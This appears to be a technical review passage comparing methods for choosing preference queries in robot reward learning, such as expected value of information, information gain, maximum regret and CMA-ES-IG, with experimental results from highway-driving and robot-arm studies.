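The most important missing comparison is with information gain, which *Asking Easy Questions* had already used to choose trajectory queries. Testing the argument for EVOI requires a competitor that is good at reducing uncertainty. The highway car could easily have used information gain for action queries, since it had only ten pairs of actions to score. The Uncertainty baseline on the highway measures how unsure the car is, but not how much an answer would reduce that uncertainty. The robot arm's version comes closer, because it chooses the question that would reduce its uncertainty most.

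The experiments also did not compare the method with trajectory queries. The car could have asked the user to compare eight pairs of recorded drives before setting off, then used the answers to update the same 100 probabilities, with no retraining. This would have tested whether it is worth interrupting people during a drive.

The method needs few human answers, but it also needs a lot of simulated training. Training the car's 100 networks took 6 million simulated steps, equivalent to 69 days of driving at one decision per second. That is manageable in a simulator, but it would be a serious obstacle for a task that is hard to simulate.

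Finally, the test users resembled the ones used to prepare the car. The 487 test tasks came from the same random process as the 100 preparation tasks, and the real participants stated their preferences in terms of lanes and speeds. A passenger who mainly wanted to avoid lorries would have been a harder test.

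## How does it compare with other ways of learning from preferences?

Myers and colleagues' method differs from most earlier ones in what the user compares, how the robot picks a question and when it asks. Much of the evidence on these differences comes from experiments with trajectory queries, so it applies to action queries only indirectly.

### What does the user compare?

A trajectory query shows the user how each option turns out. *Asking Easy Questions* assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole movement, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles. The robot learns the weights from the user's choices.

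An action query covers only the first step, and the response model assumes that the user imagines the robot acting as well as possible afterwards. A passenger who would like the car to overtake skilfully but doubts that it can might answer "slow down". The car would treat this answer as evidence that the passenger prefers timid driving.

The advantage of action queries is speed. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people ranked robot-arm movements in sets of three. Each movement lasted nine seconds, so a set took 27 seconds to watch, whereas the highway car makes a decision every second.

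A program can also ask its user for the best action directly. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) describes a program that asks which action its user would take in a given state, including states the program might never reach. With five driving actions, an answer could carry up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. For a robot arm, however, naming the best of infinitely many gripper movements is close to giving a demonstration. Choosing between two movements is easier, if the user can tell them apart.

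#### Can people tell the options apart?

In 2017, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues chose trajectory queries by volume removal, which favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that showing the user the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score, since the robot cannot predict which copy the user will pick. Similarly, a robot that has only narrowed its user's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

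Information gain avoids this by subtracting the user's own uncertainty:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if it knew ω

If two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If the options divide the plausible users evenly and every user finds the choice obvious, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Users reported that these questions were easier than those chosen by volume removal.

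EVOI also rules out identical options, because comparing them would not change the robot's beliefs. But both measures base a question's difficulty only on the difference in reward or Q-value between the options. At β = 10, the response model gives the right answer a 95% probability when two Q-values differ by 0.3. Two gripper movements could differ by that much and still look the same to the person watching.

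Dennler and colleagues found that users do have trouble with similar-looking options. CMA-ES, one of the methods they tested, searches near the movements the user ranked highly, so it tends to offer similar ones. Their variant, CMA-ES-IG, sorts many candidate movements into clusters and shows the user the centre of each. Fourteen people used the methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small table-top robot to make expressive gestures. They rated CMA-ES-IG 5.50 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8, and CMA-ES 4.87, a significant difference. If similar movements lasting several seconds are hard to rank, two movements lasting a twenty-fifth of a second will probably be harder.

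Besides simulating both actions for the user, Myers and colleagues plan to filter out questions that would still be hard to answer.

People may also overlook the part of a movement that a question is about. Merker and colleagues had a robot tell users which features it was uncertain about and ask them to focus on those when comparing two trajectories. In their user study, these explanations significantly improved the reward function the robot learned. The highway car could likewise mention following distance when it asks a question, although the explanation would take up some of the time that an action query saves.

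### How does the robot pick a question?

Information gain measures any reduction in uncertainty about ω, whether or not it would change what the robot does. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that it wastes the user's answers to tell these functions apart. Myers and colleagues object to information gain for much the same reason, although the 2024 paper does not cite theirs.

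In their method, the designers choose a measure of how similar two reward functions are, such as whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The robot then asks the question that should make the remaining plausible reward functions as similar as possible.

In one test, a simulated robot had to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. It asked about the movements of one model of arm to learn a reward function for another. All three versions of the new method beat information gain on all three measures of success. Across their experiments, Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% in learning reward functions that carry over to a new setting. However, the answers were simulated, and the measures of success were the similarity measures the method was designed to improve. The experiments did not test how well a robot performed with the learned reward function.

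Ellis and colleagues also describe two earlier methods that focus on behaviour. Information Directed Reward Learning gathers information about the differences between policies that could still be the best. Maximum regret, which Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed in 2020, finds two plausible reward functions where acting on one would give poor results if the other were correct, then shows the user the best trajectory for each. Ellis and colleagues object that this method requires a way to find the best trajectory for any reward function. That would be less of a problem for the highway car, whose designers have already trained a network for each of its 100 driving styles.

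Maximum regret can still favour questions that EVOI rules out. In the example with timid and aggressive users, treating a timid user as aggressive loses 1, and the opposite mistake loses 2. Maximum regret multiplies the total, 3, by the probabilities of the two kinds of user, so the first question scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. After the user answers "overtake", repeating the question still scores 0.54, although its EVOI is 0. Repeating it in traffic would interrupt the driver without changing the car's next action, but repeating it before a drive could be worthwhile, because a second and third answer together might change how the car drives.

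#### Testing value against uncertainty

Cohn and colleagues compared these two aims using action queries twelve years earlier, in a paper that Myers and colleagues cite as a source for EVOI. Cohn's gain-based method estimated how much an answer would raise total future reward. The other method, Active Sampling, selected the state in which the user's action was most uncertain. It is a stronger baseline than the 2023 paper's Uncertainty baseline because, if idling on an empty road is best for every plausible user, it gives the question a score of zero, however much the Q-values vary.

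In the first test, which used simulated users, a program moved around a 21×21 grid with two hidden regions, each either good or bad. The gain-based method asked the best first question at all four discount factors tested. At a discount factor of 0.2, where only nearby rewards matter much, it stayed ahead for all five questions, and Active Sampling did no better than random questions. At 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead by the fourth question. The gain-based method picks each question as if it were the last, so it can end up with a worse set of questions overall. At 0.999, the gain-based method was ahead again.

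In a second test, on a simulated highway, the gain-based method needed about three seconds of computing time to beat Active Sampling, which scored questions about 200 times as fast. A hybrid worked best, using Active Sampling to shortlist questions and the gain-based method to choose among them.

The gain-based method was slow because it worked out a new policy for each possible answer. Myers and colleagues avoid this by using Q-values that they calculated in advance. This is also why their car never asks in the earlier example of 20 small choices. Cohn and colleagues' method would count the improvement to all 20, so the car would ask.

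#### Showing the user progress

Another drawback of information gain for the user is that the movements they are shown don't get better as the robot learns what they want. Information gain favours options that the robot currently rates as equal, because the robot can't predict which one the user will choose. Dennler and colleagues show that with their linear reward functions, this leads to options with rewards near zero once the robot's estimate is accurate.

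The researchers also tested accuracy with 100 simulated users, who each gave 30 rankings. They measured how closely the learned preferences matched the true ones on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over the session. With 4 features, information gain scored 0.93 and CMA-ES-IG scored 0.88. With 32 features, information gain scored 0.37 and CMA-ES-IG scored 0.52. The 14 real participants, who taught the robots using 4 or 6 features, ranked information gain last on average, behind CMA-ES-IG and CMA-ES. They may have disliked it even though it was learning well.

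EVOI should be less prone to this problem because it favours options that are each best for some plausible users, and the user can see the car's driving change between questions.

#### Better beliefs or better questions?

Information gain also depends on the robot's initial beliefs. Merker and colleagues start with demonstrations, keep what the robot learned about features the user demonstrated well, and discard what it learned about features the user neglected. The robot is then uncertain mostly about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about those. In simulation, this was up to 30.8% better than the standard approach when the robot could ask only a few questions. The highway car could start with a short sample of the user's own driving instead of giving all 100 styles equal probability, although people do not always want to be driven the way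 they drive.

Careful selection sometimes hardly helps. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared information gain with random selection for five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty about the reward. They used 12 simulated tasks, 60 trajectory queries per run and artificial answers, roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. The table shows how much information gain improved the network's predictions of other answers, measured by log-likelihood and averaged over the run.

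| Way of representing uncertainty | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the network's last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in 200 combinations of the network's parameters instead of in every parameter separately. With information gain, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble at predicting answers. Most of that lead came from representing uncertainty better, since choosing questions by information gain added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score. It would have been ahead of the ensemble even with random questions.

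Better predictions also did little to improve behaviour. With information gain, PreferenceEKF beat dropout by 0.25, yet policies trained on the five methods' reward functions performed about equally well. This supports judging questions by their effect on what the robot does. The experiment doesn't show that random questions would work equally well on the highway, because the system collected all its answers before it trained a policy, so there was no bad time to ask.

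### When does the robot ask?

ThriftyDAgger also decides during the run when to involve a person, but Myers and colleagues based their Uncertainty baseline only on its rule for unfamiliar states, not on its rule for risky ones. Their results therefore do not show that EVOI picks better moments to involve a person than ThriftyDAgger's full rule. In HG-DAgger, which they also describe, the person decides when to step in and so has to keep watching the robot.

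Systems that ask trajectory queries before a run have to decide when to stop asking, rather than the right moment to ask. *Asking Easy Questions* scores each question by its information gain minus a penalty, and the robot stops when every remaining question scores below zero. The penalty can depend on how long the question takes to answer, how many similar ones the user has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret.

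Information gain is measured in bits, so designers have to decide how many bits justify taking a few seconds of someone's attention. Expected value of information (EVOI) is in the same units as the reward, which makes it easier to weigh an interruption against, say, a slower drive. The 2023 method uses the same threshold c for every question, but designers could vary it, for example by raising it when the driver is busy.

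#### What if the answer comes late?

Myers and colleagues assume that the user answers immediately. Cohn, Durfee and Singh had already studied delayed answers in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012). Their program chooses a question together with a plan for what to do while waiting. It adds up the penalty for asking, the expected reward during the wait, and the value of acting on the answer from whatever state the program is in when the answer arrives.

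Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh tested this on a program that assembled a machine from three parts. The program had to choose one of three types for each part without knowing which the user preferred, and it could not change a part later. Each step before the machine was complete carried a penalty of 0.2. The program could ask one question without penalty at the start, and the answer arrived two steps later.

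The program did best when it planned the question and the waiting period together. It asked about a part it was unsure of and, while waiting, chose types for parts it was more certain about. Asking and carrying on with the original plan was also better than not asking. But when the program asked and did nothing until the answer arrived, it did worse than if it had never asked, because the delay outweighed the benefit of the answer.

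On the highway, asking "slow down or overtake?" would raise the expected reward by 0.246 if the user answered immediately. If waiting for the answer would reduce the expected reward by more than that, perhaps because the gap in the next lane is closing, the car should overtake without asking.

Myers and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the EVOI several steps ahead, so that the car could ask its question before it reaches the slower vehicle. Results from Cohn and colleagues suggest that the car should also plan how to drive while it waits for the answer. For instance, it could stay level with a gap in the next lane so that it can still either change lanes or stay behind the slower vehicle.
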